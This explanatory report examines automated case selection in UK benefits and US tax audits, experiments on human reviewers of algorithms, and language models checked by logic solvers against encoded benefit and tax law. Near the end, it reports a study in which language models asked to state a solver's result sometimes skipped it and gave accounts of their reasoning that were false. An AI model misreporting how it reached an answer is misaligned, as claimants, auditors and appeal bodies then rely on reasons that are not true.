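Both statements can be true because DWP does not count a review as a fraud investigation. In a Targeted Case Review, staff check whether a claimant is receiving the right amount. These reviews can uncover fraud, honest mistakes or underpayment, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. DWP already used automation and data matching to pick cases for them, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*. If a learned model selects a claim and a reviewer finds something suspicious and calls in an investigator, the model has not referred the claim "directly". The advances model also fits the October wording, because it refers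 requests to officials who decide on payment.

The October answer omits the number of people who reach an investigator by this indirect route, as well as figures DWP already had, such as the 7,000 rejected advances and the referral ratios by age. Spencer had asked about "investigation", but the answer used the narrower term "fraud investigation". The November assurance that staff decide everything applies to what happens after claims are selected. It does not settle how many claims the model will select, whether reviewers will know why a claim was selected, or whether DWP will review enough randomly chosen claims to tell if the model is useful.

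Reviews themselves harm some claimants. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol, whom it calls Jane, with a history of suicidal thoughts that DWP knew about. A review that began in August 2024 led to a demand for nearly £2,000 and, by her account, to a suicide attempt. DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. It began the next one less than three months after the first had ended, apologised, and restarted it in March 2026. That review ended on 20 May, and another began on 12 November, again too soon. Nothing in the report suggests that a learned model chose her. The six-month rule is a simple exclusion that requires only comparing two dates, but DWP broke it twice. Staff were involved throughout, yet she had to complain repeatedly before DWP told her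 that the reviews would stop.

### What experiments show about reviewers

The usual worry about human review is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice despite contradictory evidence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), with three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts after seeing a performance prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two studies, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, however, they followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from. The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the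 researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These results show that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to an expert. They may still have deferred too much to both, so the results are less reassuring about human review than about the use of computers.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, reports an experiment on whether reviewers correct a biased system. The team gave 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations on hiring or lending, some from a discriminatory system and others from one built to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender-biased choices, though the participants' own biases still affected them.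 In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the software.

Both experiments used invented cases. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed real ones in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding on bail received a risk assessment in randomly selected cases. Across 1,891 cases, the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions. But the algorithm's recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions, so keeping the judge was still worthwhile. The trial covered only one court and a different kind of decision, and a benefits official with a queue of files may behave differently.

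DWP hides the score from reviewers, which should prevent them from deferring to it. Hiding the score can't help them notice the kind of discrimination that Gaudeul's participants missed, because a pattern of discrimination is hard to see in a single file.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made the most influential case against relying on such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight and argued that they have two flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting bad advice and overriding it at the right times. The policies also give governments and vendors a reason to adopt faulty algorithms, since a person will supposedly catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the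 reviewing official instead of on those who chose the system.

Green would keep the official, but he wants agencies to show first that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice. He thinks the public should then be able to examine and reject that justification before the agency uses the system. Courts have also begun to examine whether humans make decisions in name only, and the EU's highest court has treated a score as a decision in itself where others rely on it heavily.

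DWP's assessment illustrates the second flaw because it gives human review as a reason for continuing to use the model but doesn't test how often the reviewers are wrong. It uses their refusals to measure the model's accuracy, so a wrongful refusal counts as a success for both the reviewer and the model. A second official could decide a random sample of the same requests without seeing the first decision, which would at least show how often two officials disagree.

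The best reply to Green is that some reviewers do catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the Allegheny child welfare tool in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). A technical fault had made the tool display wrong scores for some families. The call workers who decided whether to investigate were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores. They had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had other information to check the score against.

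*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, sets out conditions for effective review. A reviewer needs enough understanding of the system and the case, the power to change the outcome, the self-control to stay attentive, and suitable intentions. The Australian delegates lacked the power to change the outcome. The officer who checked Deanna Amato's Robodebt debt could correct it but worked from the same averaged income. A Michigan reviewer needed weekly wages from the employer, which even a careful reading of the MiDAS file could not have supplied.

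Reviewers also need enough time. An official who must close 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, which is enough to confirm that a questionnaire went unanswered but seldom enough to find out why. At an hour per file, the official could review only eight a day, so the agency would need five times as many reviewers or far fewer referrals.

Green and his critics disagree less than the dispute suggests, since a review that met all these conditions would be the kind of evidence he asks for. They differ on what an agency should do until that evidence exists. A human decision can be worth requiring before anyone has proved that it works, because the alternative in Michigan was to let software determine guilt without one. That is a reason to require human decisions in a system already in use, but a much weaker reason to build a new system on the assumption that reviewers will catch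 its mistakes.

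## American tax audits: how selection rules and audit goals shape who is examined

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, audits less than 1% of individual returns a year. For most audits of tax credits, software ranks the returns and the IRS examines the top ones without anyone reviewing the selection. The software uses a model to rank the returns that written rules make eligible. Two research teams with access to confidential tax data found that who gets audited also depends heavily on what kind of error the agency looks for.

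### The statistical score and the Dependent Database

Since the 1970s the IRS has used a statistical score to find people who have probably understated their tax. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) describes the traditional method as a form of linear discriminant analysis, which learns a weighted sum of the entries on a return that best separates incorrect returns from correct ones. The details of the current models are confidential.

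The Dependent Database covers refundable credits, which pay out money when the credit is worth more than the tax a person owes. The largest is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a wage supplement for low- and middle-income workers that was worth up to $6,143 in 2014. To claim it for a child, a taxpayer must normally be a close relative and have lived with the child for more than half the year. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, explains how the system chooses returns:

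1. Written rules check each return for signs of error, partly against outside records. One source, Kidlink, links children to their birth parents. Another, the Federal Case Registry, holds child support and custody orders.
2. A model scores the flagged returns by how likely an audit is to change them. From 2009 to 2024 this model used 44 further rules, which data mining had extracted from past audits.
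3. The IRS audits the flagged returns from the highest score down until it reaches the number it planned.

The written rules limit the model because it scores only returns that at least one of them has flagged. But most of the rules check family relationships, residence and duplicate claims, so a plumber who hides half his income but correctly claims his daughter might not break any of them.

Outside records make the rules less dependent on what the taxpayer wrote, but the records have gaps. Kidlink lists only parents, so it can't confirm that a grandmother may claim the grandchild who lives with her. In 2011 the IRS judged the custody registry too unreliable to justify denying claims without an audit. The agency still uses the registry to pick returns for audits that freeze refunds, because officials consider it a strong indicator of risk.

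GAO found that most of the written rules, and some risk scores that differed by sex, had not changed since 2001. Because the 2009 model averaged the confidence values of the rules a return broke, breaking an additional rule could lower the return's score. For example, a return that breaks one rule with a confidence value of 0.9 averages 0.9, but if it also breaks a rule with a value of 0.5, the average drops to 0.7.

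### Why the agency prefers audits by mail

In 2014 the IRS conducted 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by letter, about two thirds of them before it had paid the refund. The taxpayer has to send proof, such as school records showing where a child lives. If the taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS generally disallows the claim.

EITC audits are cheap. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts the average cost of examiners' time at $23 for an ordinary EITC return and $370 for one with substantial business income. Officials told GAO that the narrow scope of EITC audits lets the agency do more of them. They also argued that the credit needs more enforcement because of its high rate of improper payments, estimated at around 25%. The emphasis on these audits partly stems from a 1997 political deal in which the Clinton administration accepted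 tougher enforcement to preserve the credit's funding.

Budget cuts strengthened the preference. According to Black and colleagues, the IRS uses in-person audits more for people with high incomes, and between 2010 and 2019 it lost 25–40% of the examiners who conduct them, compared with 15% of its mail examiners. From 2010 to 2016, the audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% to 2.2%.

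The agency's main measure of success also favours mail audits. The no-change rate is the share of audits that leave a return as the taxpayer filed it, and the IRS counts an unanswered letter as a change. Suppose that out of 100 audits, 60 confirm an error, 10 find the return correct and 30 get no reply. The no-change rate is 10%, but among the people who replied it is 14%. The figure of 30 is realistic, since between 25% and 36% of Dependent Database audits ended without a response in fiscal years 2017 to 2022.

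GAO warned that the IRS may therefore be selecting people who are unlikely to respond, much as the Dutch benefits office may have done. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. Officials accepted that some of those who did not respond were probably entitled to their credits, but said earlier research did not suggest there were many.

### Estimating a racial gap without data on race

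The IRS does not record race, so to find out whether audit rates differed by race, Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black, using about 148 million returns for 2014. They started from the Black share of the population and updated it using the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. This method assumes that the three are independent once race is known, which is probably not quite true, so the team checked the probabilities against about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina voters, many of whom had stated their race. The probabilities were reasonably accurate.

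The team then calculated the gap in two ways. Let b be the estimated probability that a taxpayer is Black, and let Y be 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it didn't. The first estimate of the audit rate for Black taxpayers is

Σ(b × Y) / Σb.

The first method counts a person with a b of 0.7 as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This puts part of each person's audit in the wrong group, so it tends to understate the gap. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against b and takes the difference between the line's values at b = 0 and b = 1. It tends to overstate the gap, because names and neighbourhoods associated with a high b may also be associated with low income, which can raise the audit rate for people of any race. The North Carolina data showed both biases in the expected direction, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

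By the first method, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. Across both methods, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. Results were similar for other years between 2010 and 2018.

About a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants more often. Between 70% and 73% came from unequal audit rates among claimants, which were 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others by the first method. Other ways of dividing up the gap put this share between 32% and 83%, so it is uncertain. GAO's figure of 78% comes from a 2023 draft of the study. The gap was widest among unmarried men claiming dependents, where the audit rate for Black men was more than four percentage points higher.

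A largely automated process selected these returns and did not use race. Differences in underpayment could not explain the gap, because Black claimants were audited more often than others who had underpaid by similar amounts.

### How the same predictions can select different people

An invented example shows how the goal of an audit can matter. An office has two groups of 100 returns and can audit only one group. The first group has doubtful claims for children, and the second has business income that may be incomplete. The office knows the following averages, and they are correct:

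| | Doubtful child claims | Business income |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 60% | 25% |
| Tax underpaid if there is an error | $3,000 | $20,000 |
| Part of that from overclaimed credits | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected underpayment per audit | $1,800 | $5,000 |
| Expected overclaimed credit per audit | $1,800 | $500 |

If the office ranks returns by the chance of any error, it audits the child claims, finds 60 errors and recovers $180,000. Ranking by dollars owed leads it to audit the businesses instead, where it recovers $500,000 from 25 errors. Its no-change rate rises from 40% to 75%, so an official judged on that rate would have a reason to go back to auditing the child claims.

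Who gets audited also depends on which dollars the office counts. If it ranks returns by overclaimed credits, it audits the child claims again, because most of the money the businesses owe is ordinary tax. Under all three rankings, every audit could be lawful and every prediction accurate.

### What other selection policies did to the gap

Elzayn and colleagues tested this on real returns. They used data on EITC claimants from about 72,000 research audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, so that the model wouldn't learn only from people the IRS already suspected. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict either all the tax a claimant had underpaid or only the part from overclaimed refundable credits. They also simulated perfect selection, in which the agency already knows what each audit would find. Each policy selects 1.45% of claimants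 for audit, close to the real rate.

| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Ranking by predicted credit overclaims nearly reproduced the real audit gap between Black and other claimants. Ranking by predicted total underpayment reversed the gap and found 71% more money per audit. The results differed because the two groups tend to make different errors. About 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others had wrongly claimed a dependent. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure contributes, because a person who helps support an unmarried partner's child usually can't claim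 that child. Non-Black claimants disproportionately accounted for the largest amounts of hidden business income, and some of them qualified for the credit only because they had hidden so much.

The IRS's formula is confidential, so the simulation can't prove that the agency's choice of target caused the gap. But the explanation is convincing because the simulation's results closely match the real audit rates, and government documents describe the Dependent Database as a way to find people who don't qualify for credits. The target doesn't explain the whole gap, which was almost two percentage points. Even perfect knowledge of credit overclaims would have produced a gap of only 1.1 points. Uneven prediction errors may explain some of the rest. For example, the birth records of children whom Black taxpayers claimed were more likely to lack information about the father, which makes a father's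 valid claim harder to confirm.

The predictive version of the new target would also skew audits, selecting non-Black claimants nearly four times as often as Black claimants, a larger ratio than the two groups' actual underpayments would produce.

Switching the audit goal from credit overclaims to total underpayment would also make audits more expensive. The share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. Those returns cost $370 each to audit, compared with $23 for other returns, so the average cost of an audit would rise from about $33 to $345. This would be worthwhile for an agency that can hire more examiners, since the extra $312 per audit would uncover about $4,200 more in unpaid tax. An agency with a fixed budget would have to cut the number of audits by about 90%, and each dollar spent on examiners would uncover about $29 instead of $180. The $180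 figure is too high for mail audits, because the underpayments in the table come from thorough research audits, and an exchange of letters would miss some of them. Elzayn and colleagues suggest checking more business deductions by mail, which could reduce the cost.

### Income, and fairness constraints on the model

Black and colleagues used the same random audits to study income. After 2010, the IRS audited people in the second to fourth tenths of the income distribution (roughly $6,700 to $26,000) at a higher rate than people in any higher tenth, although it audits the very rich more often than most people. Yet misreporting was most common, and the amounts largest, at the top. The random audits probably understate its extent there because they miss some evasion by people with high incomes.

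More accurate models did not correct this. Among models trained to predict whether a taxpayer had underpaid by more than $200, the more flexible ones were more accurate but moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers.

The team then imposed standard fairness constraints from computer science on ten income groups. One constraint requires the IRS to audit the same share, t, of the people who misreported in every group. A stricter version also requires it to audit the same share, f, of those who reported correctly. If m is the proportion of a group that misreported, the group's audit rate is

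t × m + f × (1 − m).

An audit system can be constrained to have the same audit rate, t, for taxpayers who misreport in every group, and the same rate, f, for those who don't. As long as t is larger than f, groups that misreport more will still be audited more. With a t of 2% and an f of 0.5%, the audit rate is 0.95% in a group where 30% misreport and 1.4% in a group where 60% do. Such constraints reduced some of the disparities between income groups, but at a steep cost in revenue.

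A direct rule that the audit rate must never fall as income rises was much cheaper, losing only a modest amount of revenue. Amsterdam's reweighting changed the examples a model learned from, whereas this rule changes how the agency allocates audits after the model has scored the returns. This rule layer does limit the model's effect, because it covers the disparity in question and can override the ranking. Its weakness is that it has no independent measure of income. It uses the income that people report, so someone who hides most of their earnings counts as a low earner.

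Changing what the model predicted worked better than either kind of constraint. When the team trained it to predict how much a person had underpaid instead of whether they had underpaid, audits rose roughly with income and brought in significantly more revenue than those chosen by the unconstrained yes-or-no model. This advantage disappeared when the simulation maximised the return on each dollar of audit costs. Nearly all the audits then went to people on lower incomes, even though the model still predicted the amount underpaid.

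### What the IRS changed after 2023

IRS researchers confirmed the racial gap in 2023 and named outdated models and incomplete data about children as possible causes. That September the agency announced that it would shift audits towards high earners, partnerships and large corporations. It also planned fewer mail audits focused on the EITC and certain other refundable credits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*, the treasury secretary had directed the IRS not to use new enforcement money to raise audit rates above historical levels for people earning under $400,000. The directive did not require the IRS to reduce the existing gap.

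In 2024 the IRS replaced the scoring model in the Dependent Database with a newer machine-learning model. In the pilot, the new model selected largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate, but a high share of its audits ended because taxpayers did not reply or sent too little proof. The IRS counts these audits as changes, so the lower rate is weak evidence of an improvement. The pilot also measured revenue, which gives some indication of how serious the errors were.

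GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the no-change rate without unanswered audits, test its selection system for demographic bias and check the reliability of the two family databases. The IRS agreed to all six recommendations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by December 2025 the agency had carried out two of the 16 recommendations from this and two other reports. The racial gap may have changed since 2018, but the estimates by Elzayn and colleagues end that year, so they can't be used to measure the effect of the new model.

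The Dependent Database remains in use, and the IRS manual still referred to returns selected by its rules after a revision to reflect the 2025 tax law. Information about the agency's other systems is incomplete. GAO counted 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022, and 77 of them were still in development. The IRS did not have to disclose 65 of the 126 because they were either too sensitive or research. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency, and the list left out several tools for building criminal cases. In September 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn 2026) reported that the agency had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

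Meanwhile, the IRS lost many of the people it would need for more complex audits. It cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and over 4,000 hires in 2026 left the total mostly unchanged, according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026). The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, found that the cuts were rapid and that many experienced employees had left (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*). Audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

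Treasury leaders expect AI to help offset the staff reductions and increase tax collections, according to TIGTA (2025). Better predictions could direct the remaining examiners to the returns with the most unpaid tax. But someone still has to examine a business's accounts, and a shortage of qualified examiners makes cheap letters asking about children claimed on returns more attractive, whatever the model predicts.

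The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes reports that TIGTA has also urged the IRS to use the results of completed audits to improve its AI selection models, after finding that a high percentage of examinations ended with no change. To do this for credit audits, the IRS would first have to separate audits in which examiners confirmed an error from those in which the taxpayer never answered the IRS's letters.

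## Language models checked against encoded benefit and tax law

Researchers have also built rule layers specifically to check learned models. The model is usually a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and can read a payslip or draft a letter. Its reasoning can sound convincing without supporting its conclusion, so the researchers write the law as formal rules and use separate software to test the conclusion against them. The test can establish that the conclusion follows from the rules and the recorded facts, but not that those facts are true.

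### How the check works

The first step is to turn the law into code, a practice governments call rules as code. The OECD defines it as an official version of rules that computers can apply, as quoted in Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the practice to a New Zealand programme in 2018 and describes most later projects as pilots. The French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language that places each piece of code beside the legal text it implements so lawyers can compare the two.

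Coding a law a second time can expose mistakes in the first version. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), coding the law in Catala revealed an error in the software that CAF, the French family benefits network, uses to calculate payments. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, reports instead that the Catala version matched the official simulator and that OpenFisca, a separate rule engine, was missing a rule.

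A system that adds a language model usually works in three steps:

1. People or a language model translate the legal provisions into formal rules.
2. A language model reads the case documents and extracts facts, such as income and household size. It may also translate a proposed conclusion, or an official's explanation, into logic.
3. A solver, a program that tests logical statements mechanically, compares the conclusion with the rules and facts.

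If R stands for the rules, F for the facts and C for the conclusion, then C follows when

R and F and not-C

cannot all be true together. The solver searches for a situation in which the rules and facts hold but the conclusion is false. If no such situation exists, the conclusion follows.

### Valid reasoning from false facts

In an invented example, a mother and her daughter live on $1,600 a month. A household is eligible for a food benefit if and only if its monthly income is at most $1,400 for one person or $1,900 for two. A language model reads the application and proposes a decision.

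| Facts the model extracted | Proposed decision | Solver's result | Correct for this family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,600, two people | Refuse | Contradicts the rules | No, and the solver catches it |
| $1,600, one person | Refuse | Follows from the rules | No |
| $2,600, two people | Refuse | Follows from the rules | No |
| $1,600, two people | Pay | Follows from the rules | Yes |

In the second row, the model left out the daughter, and in the third it misread a digit. Both refusals are logically valid, meaning they would have to be correct if the facts were correct. Running the solver again would give the same answers. To catch these mistakes, the office would need other evidence, such as a payroll record for the income and a population register for the household.

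The Dutch rule engine had the same weakness when it multiplied unverified childcare hours by the correct rate. A solver would also have passed Robodebt's false debts if it had received the averaged income as fact.

### Checking the explanations in California's benefit letters

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents the most direct application to benefits. Its neuro-symbolic framework, which combines a learned model with formal logic, covers CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance programme SNAP. When a county refuses, cuts or ends the benefit, it must send a notice that explains the legal basis. The framework checks whether that explanation can justify the decision. The check works the same way whether a person, a rule engine or a learned model made the decision.

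OpenAI's language model o1 translated California's CalFresh regulations into rules, each with a citation to its source, and also translated the explanations from the notices. The solver Z3 then tested whether the rules, facts, explanation and outcome could all be true together. If they couldn't, Z3 listed a set of provisions that conflicted with them.

In one case, San Diego County ended benefits for a man who lived alone, saying his gross income was too high. He earned $728.11 a month at Target and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. The framework compared this total with a limit of $2,082 and found the explanation consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, Z3 reported a contradiction and identified the income provision.

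Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla did the same with 50 appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, making 100 tests with the reversed copies. The solver gave the expected result in all but 10% of the student status tests and in every test in the other categories. The framework was less accurate at identifying the provision at issue. Its F1 score, which combines the share of listed provisions that were correct with the share of correct provisions that were listed, ranged from 0.83 for citizenship to 0.51 for income. If the list always included the expected provision, a score of 0.51 means about a third of the listed provisions were the expected ones.

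These contradictions were easy to find, since a county is unlikely to approve a benefit because someone's income is too high. A faulty letter is more likely to cite last year's limit or the wrong income, and the reversed copies did not test for either error. The facts also came from hearing decisions, written after both sides had given evidence. A county checking its letters before sending them would have less complete records.

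The framework also tests only whether a decision is consistent with the law, which is a weaker test than whether the decision follows from it. The published income rule makes a household above the limit ineligible but doesn't specify when a household is eligible. If the man's income had been $1,000 and the county had refused him anyway, the rule wouldn't have applied to him, so it wouldn't have contradicted the refusal. The system could still catch the error if it recorded as a fact the county's claim that his income exceeded the limit, because the figures would contradict that claim. Encoding the conditions under which the county must pay would be more reliable.

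### Tax calculations with and without a solver

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested language models on 100 invented US tax cases. The cases come from a dataset called SARA, whose creators edited nine sections of the tax code to remove ambiguities. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the tax owed to the nearest dollar. The solver was Prolog, a programming language for logic. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5:

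| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculates the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 translates the law and the facts, and Prolog calculates | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| People encode the law, GPT-5 translates the facts with five worked examples, and Prolog calculates | 86 | 9 | 5 |

When GPT-5 had to translate the law as well, about a fifth of its answers were wrong (13 of 66). With rules and examples that people had encoded, the share fell to about 9% (9 of 95). Much of the improvement therefore depended on human work that an agency would have to repeat whenever the law changed. But the pattern varied between models. OpenAI's o3 got 56 cases right on its own and 75 when it translated everything for the solver.

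The system gave no answer if the program failed or ran for more than ten seconds. A stricter version also gave no answer if two attempts disagreed. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted an answer from GPT-4.1 only if the model's own calculation matched the solver's, the system got 47 cases right and none wrong, but left 53 for a person to handle.

The number of errors is also a poor measure of harm. The team estimated the average cost per return by adding up overpaid tax, penalties for large underpayments and $270 for each refusal, the average cost of filing a US return. The best method with GPT-5 cost $15.78 per return. The same method with GPT-4.1 got one more case right but cost $248 per return, probably because of a few very large mistakes.

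Some of these scores may reflect memorised answers. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, found signs that many models had seen SARA during training, so they changed the amounts in the rules and cases and tested 12 models again. On yes-or-no questions that required arithmetic, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 73% when it worked alone. When it only translated the facts and question for Prolog, its accuracy stayed at 95%. This stability is an advantage for benefits agencies, whose income limits change regularly.

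On questions without arithmetic, GPT-5 answered 90% correctly alone and 81% with Prolog. People wrote the rules in this experiment, so the remaining errors probably came mostly from translating the facts or the question.

### When the code misstates the law

In experiments reported by Digital Government Hub, researchers at Georgetown University tested whether GPT-4o could encode benefit rules by asking it to fill in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without the states' policy documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right. With them, it got all but one category right in each state. For Georgia, the document collection lacked a passage the model needed, and the model filled in a wrong value instead of leaving the field empty.

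The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write a program that decides who in Georgia must register for work under SNAP. They tried three ways of giving instructions, and none produced a fully correct program. In one attempt, the model first summarised the policy but left out that people aged 51 to 59 can be exempt if they are medically unfit or care for a child under six. Later steps added more mistakes, and the final program didn't run.

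GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at this. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs. They corrected the programs using one set of sample returns, then tested them on 51 others, which accountants had written. For tax year 2024, GPT-6's program got all 51 right, Claude Opus 5.5's got 92% right and GPT-5.5's got only 35% right. GPT-5.5 had miscoded the line that calculates refunds, so every return with a refund was wrong.

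Even a perfect score leaves some of the program untested, because the 51 returns tested only 73% of its branches, the paths it follows for different circumstances. Han and colleagues also selected 50 cells, or lines of the forms, at random and compared Opus 5.5's code for them with a reference program. They proved that the two versions were equivalent for 43 cells and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. Opus 5.5 was wrong in six of these, or 12% of the sample, although its programs had calculated about 98% of cells correctly in the tests. In the seventh, the reference program wrongly gave widowed taxpayers a $400,000 allowance instead of $200,000.

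The CalFresh framework contains a similar mistake. The regulation requires students to meet at least one exemption to be eligible. The rule printed in the paper's appendix instead states that every student has an exemption, and doesn't mention eligibility. Taken literally, it would make Z3 report a contradiction when a county correctly refused a student without an exemption. Because o1 translated both the regulations and the counties' explanations, it could also make the same mistake in both, and Z3 would then find no contradiction.

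The San Diego case shows how easily a program could apply the wrong provision. The hearing decision lists two income limits for a person living alone, an ordinary limit of $1,354 and the $2,082 limit for people in a special category. The man's income exceeded both, so the choice of limit made no difference. For someone with an income of $1,700, that choice would determine whether they could get food assistance.

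Bae tested an encoding of the law that determines which Korean companies count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and funding benefits. The test compared the code's results with 10,901 yearly declarations by listed companies. Agreement rose from 83–86% to 89–90% after Bae added a transitional provision, located outside the main text of the law, that let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. A solver would have enforced the incomplete version without reporting a problem, but comparing it with the declarations revealed the omission. The declarations may also contain mistakes, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the code is wrong.

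### Terms that need judgment

Some legal terms have no single correct translation. CalFresh counts income that a household "reasonably anticipates", and the county must leave out any part that is uncertain. At the hearing, the man in San Diego said his unemployment benefits might end that month. Without them, his income would have been $728.11, well below both limits. A solver can compare his income with a limit, with or without the benefits, but someone must first decide how certain the next payment is.

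Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, reviewed 400 examples from a dataset on confidentiality agreements that records whether a statement follows from a contract. They found that 71 of the examples marked as following did so only with an assumption the contract left unstated. For instance, one contract covered information disclosed in any form. A lawyer would normally include spoken information, but a solver needs an explicit rule that speech is a form of disclosure. Deciding which assumptions to add is legal interpretation, and the study's two annotators agreed on only 81% of labels.

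Judgments under vaguely worded rules can also change over time. Bae examined German rules that require hospitals to perform a minimum number of certain treatments. Insurers can challenge a hospital's entitlement if they have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64%. The hospitals' circumstances may also have changed, but a program with a fixed numerical threshold could not have reproduced these decisions.

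### Reasons that people can trace, and cases a system can refuse

These systems still have advantages. When each encoded rule has a citation, a person who loses a benefit can find the provision behind the decision and dispute either the rule or the facts. An auditor can rerun the program and get the same result. A county could check every letter before sending it, and a claimant's lawyer could use the same tool to prepare an appeal.

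A solver can also detect when the facts are insufficient. In the invented example, suppose the application gives an income of $1,600 but doesn't make clear whether the daughter lives with her mother. The solver can test whether "eligible" follows and then whether "ineligible" follows. Neither does, because the answer depends on the household's size, so the system can withhold a decision and request the missing information. The office still needs someone to resolve any case the system leaves undecided, and should keep paying existing recipients in the meantime.

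The system will withhold an answer on an open term only if the designers build that in. If they define "reasonably anticipated" as last month's income, the solver will return a firm answer in every case. If they leave the term to an official, the system can do the remaining calculation after the official decides.

These checks work only if the solver actually runs. Wang and colleagues gave five language models formal versions of the contracts and asked them to report what the solver, Z3, would conclude. All five sometimes reported results that differed from Z3's. The models' answers were often more accurate by the dataset's labels, partly because their translations into logic were incomplete and Z3 could use only what the translations contained. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reported results were 83% accurate, compared with 74.5% for Z3. But when a model skips the solver, its account of how it reached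 the answer is false even if the answer is right, so its stated reasons are not a reliable record for an appeal.

None of these studies covers live decisions. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used real appeals but did not test the framework in a county's daily work, and both experiments on tax calculations used invented cases with clearly stated facts. Claimants send blurred photographs, conflicting payslips and letters about future changes, so extraction errors may be more common in practice. An agency could measure these errors without affecting anyone's benefit by running a system on closed cases in which an employer had later confirmed the income.

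## How European and Australian law treats rules and scores

Adding a hand-written rule or an official's signature to a system can change which laws apply to it. Two EU laws matter most for benefit checks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about people, whether or not the software learned from data. The AI Act covers only software that counts as AI. Australia has no general law on automated government decisions, but its parliament is considering a bill that would cover both simple rules and learned models.

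### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR generally bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, for example where the person has explicitly consented or where a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards.

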